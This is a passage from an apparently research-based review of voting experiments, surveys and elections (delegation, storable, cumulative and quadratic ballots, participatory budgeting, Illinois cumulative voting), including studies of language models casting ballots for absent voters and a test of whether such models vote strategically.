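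The students then chose a method for ten more rounds and split almost evenly. In the version where groups could talk before voting, 88% chose simple majority. This makes sense because people who have shared their hints can all vote for the same answer without needing weights. But students also tended to choose whichever method had earned them more so far, which depended partly on luck. If an organiser asks people which ballot they prefer, their answers may similarly depend on whether they won the last vote.

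### Giving one's vote to an expert

Voters who know little about a question can abstain or, under some methods, delegate their vote to someone better informed. Delegation is a form of weighted voting in which voters set one another's weights.

Campbell, Casella and colleagues compared the two choices in *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (2022). In their first experiment, groups of five had one expert and groups of 15 had three. Everyone knew who the experts were, and each delegated vote went to one of them at random. In the groups of 15, the experts' information was correct 70% of the time, and the other members' between 50% and 70% of the time. All members wanted the group to be right.

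When non-experts delegate their votes to known experts, the group loses what the non-experts know. If all 15 people vote according to their information, the group is right about 83% of the time. If the 12 non-experts all delegate, this falls to about 77%, because two experts who are wrong, or sometimes just one, can now decide the result. Campbell and colleagues prove that a little delegation can improve on everyone voting, but only people whose information is close to a coin toss should delegate, and someone who is right 55% of the time should still vote.

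Participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have, and their groups were right less often than if everyone had voted. In a separate treatment, participants could abstain but not delegate, and they abstained about as often as was optimal in theory. Abstention still brought no clear gain over everyone voting, partly because some participants voted against their own information.

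The exact percentages might have encouraged people to delegate, since anyone who sees 55% next to an expert's 70% may feel that their own vote is worthless. Campbell and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment online without telling people the percentages. Participants briefly watched moving dots, some of which moved together, and judged whether those dots were going left or right. The best-performing fifth counted as experts, and groups had 5, 15 or 125 members.

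About half the participants delegated when they could, and between a quarter and a third abstained when they could do that instead. Groups were right most often when everyone voted, slightly less often when people could abstain, and least often when they could delegate. This order held even though about one participant in ten did worse than chance over 120 tasks.

Groups can also rely too much on experts without transferring any votes. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, gave every member of a committee the same expert opinion, which was more accurate than any member's private information. Members followed it too closely, so their votes no longer combined their private information, and the committees' decisions were much worse.

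People seem to handle abstention better than delegation. Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray (2019) found in *Information Aggregation and Turnout in Proportional Representation* that poorly informed participants abstained, as theory predicts, which left more influence to those who knew more. Organisers of a vote on a technical AI question might therefore do better to allow blank votes than to offer a list of experts to delegate to.

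### Questions that mislead most people

The experiments with hints and dots mostly tested people who were more likely to be right than wrong. In *The dark side of the vote*, Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2019) deliberately included questions on which most people make the same mistake. Their 291 participants, all students in Copenhagen, answered 30 quiz questions with two possible answers each. Twenty-five worked alone, and the rest voted in groups of five and earned money whenever their group was right.

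The researchers classed a question as easy if at least 60% of the 25 students had answered it correctly, and as misleading if at most 40% had. Some voting groups received no information about earlier votes. Others learned how many earlier voters had chosen each answer, or what percentage had been right, but not which answer was correct.

| Questions | Individual votes, no information | Group decisions, no information | Group decisions, shown earlier votes | Group decisions, told earlier success rate |
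|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76% correct | 87% | 97% | 90% |
| Hard | 50% | 53% | 41% | 50% |
| Misleading | 36% | 28% | 8% | 29% |

When voters could not see earlier votes, groups did better than individuals on easy questions and worse on misleading ones, as the jury theorem predicts. Seeing earlier votes increased both effects and, over all 30 questions, reduced the share of correct group decisions from 63% to 60%. Publishing early results could therefore make a common misconception harder to correct, and could also help strategic voters.

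The success rates should have helped with the misleading questions. A person who learns that most earlier voters were wrong, and has no reason to think they differ from those voters, should switch to the other answer. Some people switched, but too few to make a clear difference to group decisions.

This is a problem for multiple-vote majority rule, under which people have to recognise their weak questions and put few votes on them. The students who worked alone estimated their overall ability reasonably well, guessing that they had answered 67% of the questions correctly when the true figure was 60%. But people can know their average score without knowing which answers are wrong. Morton and colleagues didn't give anyone a vote budget. With one, participants might have put fewer votes on the misleading questions, but their weak response to an explicit warning makes this doubtful.

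### Saving votes for later decisions

Decisions in experiments on strength of preference have no correct answer, so researchers set how much money each person can win on each decision. They then know which result has the greatest total benefit.

Casella and colleagues tested storable votes with 182 students at two Californian universities. Groups of two, three or six made two or three decisions in a row. Each person had one ordinary vote per decision, plus as many bonus votes as there were decisions. For each proposal, a computer drew a value between −100 and 100 for each person. A negative value meant the person would earn money if the proposal failed. People had to decide how many bonus votes to use on each proposal before they knew what the next one would be worth to them.

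The researchers scored the results from 0 to 100. A score of 0 meant the participants earned no more than if a coin toss had settled every disagreement, while 100 meant the side with more at stake always won. Compared with one vote per decision, storable votes raised the average score by 38 points in groups of two and 4 points in groups of six. They lowered it by 3 points in groups of three, where a member who has saved votes can overrule two others with more at stake. All these results were close to the theoretical predictions.

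The gain for pairs is so large because two people who disagree always tie under one-person-one-vote, which makes the baseline a coin toss. The small change in groups of six is a better guide to larger votes, though six is still very few.

The participants didn't use the strategies that the theory assumed. In a pair with two decisions, the best plan is to cast all three available votes on the first if it is worth more than 50, and only one if it is worth less. Casting two is never optimal. But the most common pattern was to cast one vote when the value was low, two when it was moderate and three when it was high.

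This hardly affected total earnings, and in pairs it could even raise them. If both people cast two votes for values between 33 and 66, the predicted score for two decisions rises from 37 to 44. Either person could gain slightly by changing strategy, but the other would lose more. It was important to cast more votes when more money was at stake, and most participants did this consistently. Storable votes therefore seem to work even when people's strategies are imperfect.

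### Spreading votes over several issues

Storable votes require people to guess what will matter later. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009), in *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict*, removed this difficulty by showing people all the issues at once. They ran nine sessions in Barcelona, each with 18 students and 50 rounds. In each round, students were randomly paired with someone who disagreed with them on every issue, and both divided six votes among two, three or six issues. Whoever put more votes on an issue won it, and a coin toss settled ties.

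This is cumulative voting across questions. The scores below again run from 0 (a coin toss on every issue) to 100 (the greatest possible total benefit). The last two rows show simulations based on the values the researchers gave the students.

| | Two issues | Three issues | Six issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' actual ballots | 80 | 87 | 90 |
| Equilibrium strategies | 81 | 97 | 98 |
| Random ballots that never give more votes to a less valued issue | 71 | 74 | 75 |
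| Sincere rankings, with each issue won by whoever ranks it higher | 74 | 84 | 93 |

Even random ballots do fairly well if people never put more votes on an issue they value less than on one they value more. Only 4% of the students' ballots broke this rule. As with storable votes, people could get most of the available benefit without working out the best strategy.

With six issues, sincere rankings would have done slightly better than the students' actual ballots, even though people would only have had to rank the issues rather than decide how many votes to give each. This suggests that a vote budget can be more complicated than necessary, although the simulation assumes that everyone ranks honestly, which strategic voters might not do.

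The total score also does not show that, with six issues, about a third of the results could have been changed to make at least one person better off without making the other worse off. Under the equilibrium strategies, this would have been true of only 6%.

Students became more strategic with practice. With two issues, the best ballot puts all six votes on the more valuable one, even if one is worth 350 cents and the other 250. Students did this on about 40% of ballots in the first round and almost 90% in the last, and many of them had begun by dividing their votes roughly in proportion to the values. An organiser should therefore be careful about using repeated cumulative votes to measure how much people care, because after enough practice the ballots may only show which question each person cares about most.

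Concentrating votes on one issue can also reduce voters' combined earnings. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer give an example in which one person values two issues at 50 and 550 cents, and the other values them at 250 and 350. If both put all their votes on the second issue, they tie on both issues and can expect to earn a total of 600 cents. If they divided their votes roughly in proportion to the values, each would win one issue and they would earn a total of 800.

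None of these experiments tested quadratic voting, but the students' early ballots provide some indirect evidence about it. Many beginners divided their votes in proportion to their stakes without being told to, and in a large vote that is usually the best quadratic ballot. Quadratic voting might therefore suit inexperienced voters better than cumulative voting. However, the same students might have found the quadratic rule confusing, and a proportional ballot isn't always best when only two people vote.

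### Winning a seat for a minority

When people elect several winners from one list, cumulative voting has a different purpose, which is to help minorities win seats. In *Minority Representation in Multimember Districts*, Gerber, Morton and Rietz (1998) compared it with straight voting, under which a voter can't give more than one vote to the same candidate. Their elections had two seats, two candidates backed by the majority and one backed by a minority. The minority's candidate won a seat significantly more often under cumulative voting.

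The minority did less well when its voters saw a substantial difference between the two majority candidates. Some then gave one vote to the majority candidate they preferred instead of giving both to their own candidate. Suppose 35 of 100 voters belong to the minority, and the other 65 divide their votes equally between the majority's two candidates. If all 35 give both votes to their own candidate, that candidate gets 70 votes to each rival's 65 and wins a seat. If six of them split their votes, their candidate gets 64 and loses.

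Splitting isn't necessarily a mistake, because these voters may care a great deal about which majority candidate wins. But it shows that the choice of opponents can affect a minority even when the ballot stays the same. For example, if people were choosing principles for a chatbot, a minority that strongly disliked one popular proposal might use its votes to support a milder alternative, and its own proposal might then lose.

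Cumulative voting can also give a minority more reason to vote. *Minority Turnout and Representation under Cumulative Voting. An Experiment* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) reports an experiment in which voting had a cost. Cumulative voting increased both the minority's share of seats and its turnout relative to the majority's. Everyone had the same number of votes, so the minority gained without the organisers deciding who deserved extra weight.

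### Paid stakes and real values

In the experiments on strength of preference, participants saw on a screen exactly how much each result was worth to them. Someone voting on whether a voice assistant may imitate accents has to work out how much the result matters to them, and may change their mind while filling in the ballot. Payment may also make trade-offs easier to accept. A student can give up an issue worth 50 cents to win one worth 550, but a person who thinks a chatbot's answers on abortion are morally wrong may refuse to trade that issue for another.

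The experiments on storable votes and vote budgets also left out one of the hardest problems for equal budgets, which is a group that has more at stake than other people on almost every question, like the blind users in the earlier example. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer made each person's values add up to 600 cents, so everyone had the same total at stake. Casella and colleagues drew everyone's values from the same range, so people's stakes differed only by chance. The good scores therefore don't show that equal budgets would treat such a group well.

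Small groups also give each person more influence. In a group of five where the other four are equally likely to vote either way, one vote decides the result 37.5% of the time. Among 1,001 people, this falls to about 2.5%, even if opinion is evenly balanced. Students who vote for 50 rounds and see the result each time have a reason to learn a strategy and the chance to do so. People who vote once in a large public consultation have little reason or chance to learn one, so they might vote more honestly or take less care.

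The vote-budget experiment prevented communication and changed the pairs every round, so the students couldn't build trust or trade votes over time. Companies and campaign groups trying to influence an AI system may have allies, and would be free to build trust and trade votes.

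## Surveys, field trials and simulations on real ballots

Surveys and field trials let people vote on questions they already care about, such as immigration or a new playground, while researchers choose the ballot. The results are more realistic than those from a laboratory but harder to evaluate, because nobody can observe what an outcome is worth to a voter. Researchers rely instead on what people report or what they do afterwards.

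### Four California propositions

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them about four propositions that might appear on the state ballot that November. The propositions concerned bilingual classes in public schools, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, how long teachers must work before getting tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants first said how they would vote on each proposition, then divided 100 points among the four to show how important each was to them.

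Each person then received one of two ballots at random. The storable-votes ballot gave people one ordinary vote on each proposition and one bonus vote to add to any of them. On the quadratic ballot, they could cast four blue votes worth 1 each, three green votes worth 1.2 each, two yellow votes worth 1.5 each or one red vote worth 2. These values are close to those of a quadratic system with four credits, but voters didn't have to calculate squares. The researchers promised $250 to an organisation working in favour of any proposition that passed, so the votes had a small real effect.

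Of the people with a bonus vote, 74% used it on the proposition to which they had given the most points. On the quadratic ballot, 40% chose the single red vote, although in theory it was the best choice for only 24%. Fewer than 10% voted on all four propositions. The quadratic ballot's increasing penalty for concentrating votes therefore didn't stop people from concentrating them too much.

All four results were the same under simple majority and under the new ballots. The immigration proposition came closest to changing. An earlier draft by Casella and Sanchez shows that in the storable-votes group, it lost by 129 to 125 under simple majority, although its supporters had given it 4,340 points and its opponents only 3,468. The bonus votes could have corrected this, but the proposition still lost by 181 to 170 when they were counted. Sixteen supporters and seven opponents considered it their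 top priority but used their bonus vote elsewhere. Another 14 opponents and six supporters used their bonus vote on it although it wasn't their top priority. If all these people had used their bonus vote on their top priority, the proposition would have passed by 180 to 174. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they show how a few careless ballots can cancel the benefit of a vote budget.

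Because one set of results for each group is little evidence of how the methods would usually perform, Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 electorates per group. They drew people at random from the group, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. Each simulated voter kept the original person's opinions, points and votes. As in the laboratory experiments, scores run from 0 (coin tosses) to 100 (the side with more points always wins).

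| | Storable-votes group | Quadratic group |
|---|---|---|
| Electorates in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 35% |
| Score under simple majority | 72 | 95 |
| Score under the new ballot | 80 | 98 |
| Electorates with a minority win in which total benefit fell | 28% | 36% |

Quadratic voting and storable votes both scored higher than simple majority on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. The table also doesn't show that quadratic voting is better than storable votes, because simple majority scored much higher in the quadratic group than in the storable votes group. When the researchers combined the two groups and simulated voters' behaviour with statistical models and rules of thumb, the average scores were 97 for quadratic voting, 94 for storable votes and 90 for simple majority, but these differences were not significant either.

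Minority wins that reduced total benefit were common under the quadratic ballot, partly because people overused the red vote. In simulations based on people's actual choices, also giving everyone an ordinary vote on each proposition cut the share of electorates with a minority win from 35% to 22%. Among electorates with a minority win, the share in which total benefit was reduced dropped from 36% to 17%.

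Two features of the study may have favoured the new ballots. Casella and Sanchez had tried out ten propositions on 94 people and picked four that were clear, unlikely to end in a landslide and important to some voters. A minority has a better chance of winning on such questions than on a typical ballot. Everyone also had the same 100 points, so the scores don't reflect any differences in how much people had at stake overall.

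### Quadratic ballots and rating scales

Organisers who only want advice could skip the vote and ask people to rate each proposal. The usual tool is a Likert scale, with answers that might run from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". People can give the strongest answer to every question.

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) compared rating scales with quadratic voting in a survey of about 3,200 registered American voters. The survey covered ten policies, including a higher minimum wage and a ban on most abortions. One group rated each policy on a seven-point scale, another divided 100 quadratic voting credits among the policies, and a third did both.

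The quadratic ballot took 132 seconds on average, compared with 102 for the rating scale. People revised about five answers on the quadratic ballot and one on the rating scale. Almost as many people finished the quadratic ballot (65% compared with 68%), but they rated the experience slightly lower, at 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5. Some complained that they couldn't express how they really felt.

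Quarfoot and colleagues interpret the revisions as a sign of careful thought. They may be partly right, but people also had to revise their ballots to stay within the budget. Many tried to use every credit, and surprisingly few cast zero votes on a policy, possibly because people with a few credits left over bought single votes on policies they had no opinion about. Such votes could decide a close result. Letting people buy fractions of a vote or save unused credits might reduce this problem.

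The quadratic answers were also less extreme, partly because the credit budget limits extreme answers. Ten votes on one policy use all 100 credits, and a voter who spreads the credits evenly across the ten policies gets only about three votes on each. People with extreme opinions on all ten would have to look moderate on most of them.

Better evidence comes from the end of the survey, which offered information on how to take action on each policy. People who rated a policy "very strongly in favor" asked for this information 42% of the time, as did people who cast three or more quadratic votes for a policy. But within the quadratic group, those who cast four or more votes were more likely to ask than those who cast three. The quadratic ballot therefore distinguished between supporters whom the rating scale had grouped together, although asking only meant ticking a box, which takes little commitment.

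*I can show what I really like* (2021) tests how well quadratic ballots match people's choices about money. According to a summary by the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), the researchers asked people how they would divide donations among several options if they won $35. The options were charities in one experiment and aspects of watching videos in the other. Quadratic answers matched the donations significantly better than Likert ratings did, and medium or large credit budgets worked better than small ones.

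However, dividing $35 among charities is itself a budgeting task, so it resembles a quadratic ballot more than a rating scale. The comparison also doesn't show whether it mattered that each extra vote for an option used more credits than the last, because a cumulative ballot would make people choose between options too.

A simpler alternative is to ask people both what they think about each issue and how important it is to them. In an experiment with a representative American sample, this extra question helped identify people who cared enough to act on their opinions, although quadratic ballots did so most consistently. The extra question may be enough for an advisory survey, but in a binding vote everyone could claim that every issue was extremely important.

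### The effort of filling in a quadratic ballot

*Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how much mental effort quadratic ballots require. Forty people in an American college town divided credits among either 6 or 24 social causes. Half voted using a plain list, while the other half first sorted the causes into those they felt positive, neutral or negative about. Everyone then completed a standard questionnaire that measures workload from 0 to 100.

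| Average workload | 6 causes | 24 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 43.2 | 34.6 |
| Sorting first | 35.4 | 42.0 |

With only ten people in each group, none of these differences was statistically significant. The interviews showed that eight of the ten people with the long plain list compared only a few causes at a time, while nine of the ten who first sorted the long list thought about wider effects on society. A lower workload with a longer list may therefore mean that people have stopped trying to compare everything.

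Of the 40 participants, 39 said that working out their own preferences was mentally demanding. Most also found it hard to decide how many votes to cast. A quarter found it tiring to keep track of their credits, although the screen showed how many were left. Some settled for a ballot that was good enough, and one person said that a cause might get many more votes if it came first. Organisers can reduce this effect by randomising the order of the options for each voter. Cheng and colleagues did not include a group with one vote per question, so they could not measure how much extra effort a quadratic ballot takes.

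Wellings (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, describes a test of displays that help people keep track of their tokens under cumulative voting. The paper suggests that the findings also apply to quadratic voting, with some extra explanation. It may be hard to explain that each additional vote for the same option uses more tokens than the last.

### Ballots for public projects

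Participatory budgeting lets researchers compare types of ballots in real decisions. A city sets aside public money, and residents vote on which projects to fund. An approval ballot lets each resident pick up to a fixed number of projects. A knapsack ballot lets them pick any number, as long as the total cost fits the budget.

Approval and knapsack ballots are both quick to fill in. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) reports that in Boston in 2015, residents took a median of 61 seconds to approve up to four of ten projects and 70 seconds to fill in a knapsack ballot. They had already seen the projects on the approval ballot, which probably made the knapsack ballot faster. But voting times were still reasonable when Boston made the knapsack ballot its official ballot in 2016.

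In *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, Gelauff and Goel (2024) analyse data from a platform that has hosted more than 150 budgeting processes. Residents spent longer on more complex ballots but were no more likely to abandon them. In most elections, people chose significantly more expensive projects with approval ballots than with knapsack ballots. This makes sense because every project uses up one choice on an approval ballot, but an expensive one takes up more of the budget on a knapsack ballot. The effect may not apply to votes on AI behaviour, where most options have no obvious price.

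Fairstein, Benadè and Gal tested a wider range of ballots in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023), using projects from real elections and showing them on a city map. As *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) reports, they assigned 1,800 online participants to one of six formats:

- approving five projects
- approving every project above a set level of value
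- filling in a knapsack ballot
- giving each project a score
- ranking projects by value
- ranking projects by value for money

Most formats took about the same time and seemed about equally easy, but ranking by value for money took significantly longer. Approving five projects did best on every measure, by a small margin.

Another experiment, with 180 students in Zurich, seems to contradict this. The students found it easiest to approve as many projects as they liked, but considered this the least suitable of six ballots. They preferred to rank five approved projects or divide ten points among five projects. How suitable they found a ballot depended mainly on how well it let them express their views, and hardly at all on how easy it was.

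The two findings are compatible. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal's participants each used one format, while the Zurich students tried all six and could see what the simplest one left out. The approval ballot that did well in the larger experiment also limited people to five projects, whereas the one that did badly in Zurich had no limit. A modest limit may make people set priorities without requiring arithmetic.

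### The counting rule and equal shares

Ballots record what people want, but the organiser needs a counting rule to turn them into winners. Different rules can produce different winners from the same ballots.

Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The method of equal shares instead gives each voter an equal part of the public budget, which can go only to projects that voter supports. A project wins if its supporters have enough money left to pay for it together.

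Suppose 100 residents have $100,000 to spend and seven projects cost $20,000 each. Sixty residents approve projects A to E, and the other 40 approve F and G. Under the usual rule, A to E win with 60 votes each and use up all the money. Under equal shares, each resident controls $1,000. The 60 have $60,000, enough for three of their five projects, and the 40 have $40,000, enough for both of theirs.

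A cumulative ballot could produce the same result without changing the counting rule. If everyone had ten points and spread them evenly over the projects they liked, F and G would get 200 points each and A to E only 120 each. F and G would win, leaving enough money for three of the other five. But cumulative voting protects the minority only if its members don't spread their points over too many projects, so it requires more coordination than equal shares.

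Recounting real ballots isolates the effect of the counting rule. In a simulation based on approval ballots from Warsaw, equal shares raised the average number of winning projects a voter had approved from 4.5 to 6. The proportion of voters who had approved at least one winning project rose from 87% to 93%. But these projects were cheaper on average, and the total cost of those a voter had approved fell from an average of 27% of the city's budget to 24%.

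The counting rule also affects how much the ballot format matters. In the experiment with 1,800 participants, the winners under the usual rule depended heavily on the ballot format and on how many people voted. Under equal shares, the format made little difference, and the results were stable even when only a quarter to half of the people voted. In the Zurich experiment, people found equal shares harder to understand than the usual rule but considered it fairer and more trustworthy.

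In 2023, the Swiss city of Aarau combined equal shares with a cumulative ballot. Pournaras (2025), who favours both methods, reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that 1,703 people voted on 33 projects with a budget of 50,000 francs. Each voter divided ten points among at least three projects. The minimum was meant to stop people from putting all their points on one project. They could still give one project eight points and two others one each, but few did.

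Because Aarau introduced both methods together, comparing it with other cities can't show which one made a difference. Recounting Aarau's ballots under the usual rule helps, but residents might have voted differently if the city had used that rule. They might also have proposed different projects, because they knew about the voting methods when they submitted their ideas.

Equal shares is no use for a single yes/no question, because the one result can't be divided. It could help people choose ten principles for a chatbot's constitution from a longer list. If each principle took up one place, a group making up a tenth of all voters could secure a place for a principle they agreed on.

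### AI models as stand-ins for absent voters

Low turnout is common in participatory budgeting. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI Voting*, simulated AI models voting on behalf of people who stayed away. They used three language models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B) and, for comparison, a conventional machine-learning model. The data came from Aarau's vote on 33 projects, a survey there with five projects, and three American presidential elections.

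The researchers gave the language models a profile of each person, based on survey answers about age, education, politics and the kinds of project the person liked. The models filled in a ballot for that person. In the American elections, the models chose between two candidates, and in Aarau they approved projects, scored them or divided points among them. The researchers measured how often the AI ballot and the person's own ballot put two options in the same order.

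The average agreement was 82% in the American elections, 27% for the five-project survey and 5% for Aarau's 33 projects. The 82% is less impressive than it looks because a coin toss between two candidates would be right half the time and the profiles included political views. The models were also less consistent than people when the ballot format changed. People's choices stayed 97% consistent, compared with 72% for GPT-3.5 and 78% for Llama3-8B. Llama scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 partly because it tended to choose from the same small set of projects.

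The overall results matched much better than the individual ballots. For example, if a model swaps two people's votes, both ballots are wrong but the totals stay the same. Agreement on the winners averaged 69% under equal shares and a similar proportional rule called Phragmén's method, much higher than under the usual rule. Equal shares usually chooses more projects, which makes overlap more likely, but its agreement was still higher when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

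Majumdar and colleagues then removed the ballots of people whose survey answers suggested low political engagement, low trust or weak digital skills, and replaced some of them with AI ballots. The AI ballots brought the results closer to those with everyone voting. The improvement was larger when they replaced these people's ballots than when they replaced those of randomly chosen people, and larger under the proportional rules than under the usual one.

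Much of this success probably comes from the counting rule. In Aarau, equal shares kept 84% of the winners even when 80% of the voters were missing and no AI replaced them. If missing ballots change the winners so little, many bad ballots will also change them little. The good overall results therefore don't show that the models accurately predicted what individual people wanted.

The simulated absentees were also people who had voted and answered surveys. Real absentees may hold different views, and a developer may know much less about them. Agreement fell most when the researchers left people's project preferences out of the profiles, and these are the details an organiser is least likely to have about someone who never takes part.

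The language models are now old, and newer ones may predict ballots better. But greater accuracy would not settle who should control the models that vote for absent people. In one simulation, 126 people voted and another 126 stayed away, and AI models voted for 94 of those who stayed away. A company that supplied a single model for all 94 would control more than two-fifths of the vote, so a small bias in the model could decide close questions.

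### Whether language models vote strategically

A stand-in that votes honestly may serve a person worse than one that votes strategically. If many stand-ins run on the same model, they might all make the same strategic change at once and overshoot.

There is still little direct evidence on whether language models vote strategically. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) found no earlier study that measured this. They designed a test but report no results for any language model. The test has 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five options. The model is given its preferences, the voting rule and everyone else's ballots, then votes. A program checks every possible ballot to see whether a misleading one would have brought the model a better result. Such a ballot exists in exactly half of the elections.

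The test can therefore distinguish skill from luck. A voter who fills in ballots at random gets a better result than an honest voter in 22% of the elections where this is possible, but also casts a misleading ballot in 93% of the elections where it can't help. A skilled strategic voter would cast a misleading ballot only when doing so would improve the result. The instructions also vary. For example, the model may be told that honest voting is important or that it should get the best result it can.

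Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Some ranking methods were much easier for the networks to manipulate than others. This shows that machines can learn strategic voting, but not that a chatbot would do it without being told to. The new test also leaves out cumulative and quadratic ballots, where a model would have to divide a budget as well as choose which options to support.

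### What hypothetical ballots leave out

Participants in most of these surveys had little reason to manipulate the result. In Quarfoot and colleagues' survey, casting ten votes on the minimum wage had no effect on the wage itself. In the California study, a vote could send $250 to a campaign, but the survey gave participants no way to find allies. They saw how other people had answered only at the end, when the researchers showed them a poll from the earlier trial with 94 people and let them change their answers. Very few did. Good results in such conditions show that people can use a ballot sensibly, but not that the ballot would still work well if a company with millions of dollars at stake campaigned to influence the result.

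Very little manipulation might have been enough to pass the immigration proposition in the quadratic group, where it failed by 124.6 to 124.4. A single supporter could have reversed the result by switching from yellow votes to a red one and putting it on immigration, which would have added half a vote. Under simple majority, the proposition failed by 136 to 130, and four opponents would have had to change sides to reverse that. People also had no chance to learn from earlier rounds, whereas the students in the Barcelona laboratory concentrated their votes far more after 50 rounds of practice.

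Recounts and simulations have a similar weakness, because they apply a new rule to ballots that people cast under an old one. Under equal shares, for example, a resident might leave out a popular project that is sure to win without their support and save their share of the budget for something else. A recount of old ballots can't show how many people would do this once they understood the rule.

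## Real elections and working systems

When a vote decides who holds office or receives money, parties and campaigners have a reason to study the rules and years to learn them. Elections therefore reveal behaviour that surveys miss. But places do not choose their voting methods at random, so it is often unclear whether the method caused what followed.

### Illinois, 1870 to 1980

After the American Civil War, Republicans dominated northern Illinois and Democrats dominated the south. *Game Theory and Cumulative Voting in Illinois* (Sawyer and MacRae, 1962) reports that districts north of a line across the state near Springfield elected 52 Republicans and no Democrats to the 1867 assembly, while districts south of it elected 24 Democrats and 8 Republicans.

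In 1870, Illinois voters approved cumulative voting for the state's lower house by 99,022 to 70,080, according to Illinois Issues' *History of cumulative voting, 1870-1970*. Each district elected three members, and each voter had three votes to divide among candidates or give to one. In the first election, all but one of the 51 districts elected members of both parties. The Democrats' share of northern seats rose from zero to 34%, and the Republicans' share of southern seats rose from 25% to 38%. The three-seat districts were also new, but with ordinary voting the larger party in each district could have won all three seats, so cumulative voting probably explains most of the change.

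Third parties gained much less. In 1906, the Prohibition, Socialist and Labor parties together received 15% of the votes but won only three seats, less than 2% of the house. In a district with three seats, a group needs more than a quarter of the votes to be sure of winning one. If people chose principles for a chatbot's constitution this way, a group with 15% of the votes could be sure of getting one of its principles onto the list only if the list had room for at least six.

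The Illinois Senate is a useful comparison because the same districts each elected one senator by ordinary voting. *The effects of the cutback* compares the two chambers from 1972 to 1980. A party's statewide share of seats differed from its share of votes by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the House and 3.0 in the Senate. Most of the gap between the chambers came from 1974, when Republicans received 44% of the Senate votes but won only 35% of the seats up for election. Without that year, the averages would be 1.0 and 1.5. Statewide figures also do not show the main benefit of cumulative voting in Illinois. If each party wins every seat in its own half of the state, the totals can look fair even though neither party's supporters have a representative in the other half.

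The evidence on other minorities is mixed. Between 1979 and 1982, women held 13.5% of Illinois House seats and 7% of Senate seats, but several other states elected a higher share of women without cumulative voting. Black legislators held 9% of the seats in each chamber. FairVote's *Black Representation Under Cumulative Voting in IL* argues that the method helped Black candidates win House seats earlier than they otherwise would have, since the Senate lagged far behind in electing them until the mid-1960s. FairVote campaigns for such methods, but the long gap between the chambers supports its argument.

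Illinois voters abolished cumulative voting in 1980, after legislators angered them by voting themselves a large pay rise. The same amendment cut the House from 177 members to 118. The result therefore doesn't show how many people disliked cumulative voting, and comparing the House before and after 1980 can't separate the effect of changing the voting method from the effect of having fewer members.

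### How many candidates to run

Cumulative voting forced Illinois parties to decide how many candidates to nominate in each three-seat district, because a party that spread its votes over too many could lose seats. For example, if supporters divide their votes evenly, a party with 55% of the votes wins two seats when both parties run two candidates, but only one when it runs three against two. A party can also lose a seat by nominating too few candidates, as when a party with 80% of the votes could win all three seats but nominates only two people.

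Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021), in *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation*, note that party leaders sometimes nominated too many or too few candidates by mistake, but learned quickly and later erred mostly on the side of caution. *The effects of the cutback* cites a study by Charles Wiggins and Janice Petty, which found that parties, especially the Democrats, persistently underestimated their own strength. Neither work gives a rate of mistakes. Sawyer and MacRae found no cases of the most extreme form of caution: in more than 1,500 district elections from 1902 onwards, no party with three-quarters of the votes ran only one candidate.

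Parties were cautious about how many candidates they nominated, which left voters with little choice. In 55% of the 510 House contests between 1916 and 1934, the stronger party nominated two candidates and the weaker party nominated one, so all three were certain to win. Arthur Telcser, a state representative who defended cumulative voting, acknowledged that parties made "sweetheart deals" of this kind. Some competition moved to the primaries, where party supporters chose the candidates and could also cumulate their votes.

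The state's 1970 constitution required each party to nominate at least two candidates per district. From 1972 to 1980, only 13 of 295 House contests (4%) offered no choice, compared with 13 of 179 Senate contests (7%). But 11 of the 13 House cases came in the last two elections, because some nominees withdrew after the primary and left three candidates for three seats.

The new rule also put the weaker party at risk of winning no seats. With 30% of the votes, it was sure of a seat if it ran one candidate. If it had to run two and its supporters divided their votes equally, each would get 15%, and a rival party with 70% could win all three seats with about 23% for each candidate. The weaker party could avoid this only by persuading most of its supporters to back the same person.

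The Cato Institute argues that this kind of coordination may have strengthened party machines. Someone had to persuade surplus candidates to stand aside and tell supporters how to divide their votes, and established organisations do both better than loose groups of volunteers. A vote on AI principles could have the same problem if a few campaign groups controlled the nominations. They could agree to propose exactly as many principles as there were places, leaving the public nothing to decide.

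### American towns and voting-rights cases

Many American towns elect several council or school board members at once and give each voter one vote per seat. If people vote along racial lines, the majority can win every seat. Minority residents have challenged such elections under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and the usual remedy is to divide the town into districts, with a minority population large enough in at least one to elect its own candidate. Cumulative voting can help a minority scattered across the town, because its members can combine their votes without living in the same district.

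The political news site IVN reports about 100 current uses of cumulative voting, all resulting from voting-rights cases. These have included elections for the county commission in Chilton County, Alabama, and the school board in Amarillo, Texas. Port Chester, New York, held its first cumulative election in 2010 after a court case.

Peoria, Illinois, uses a simpler ballot for half of its city council. According to FairVote's *Fair representation voting in Illinois*, voters mark the candidates they support, and the city divides each person's votes equally among them. A voter with five votes who marks two candidates gives each 2.5 votes. Voters can't choose an uneven split such as 4 to 1, but they also don't have to add up their votes or risk casting too many. The council declined to abandon the method in 2011.

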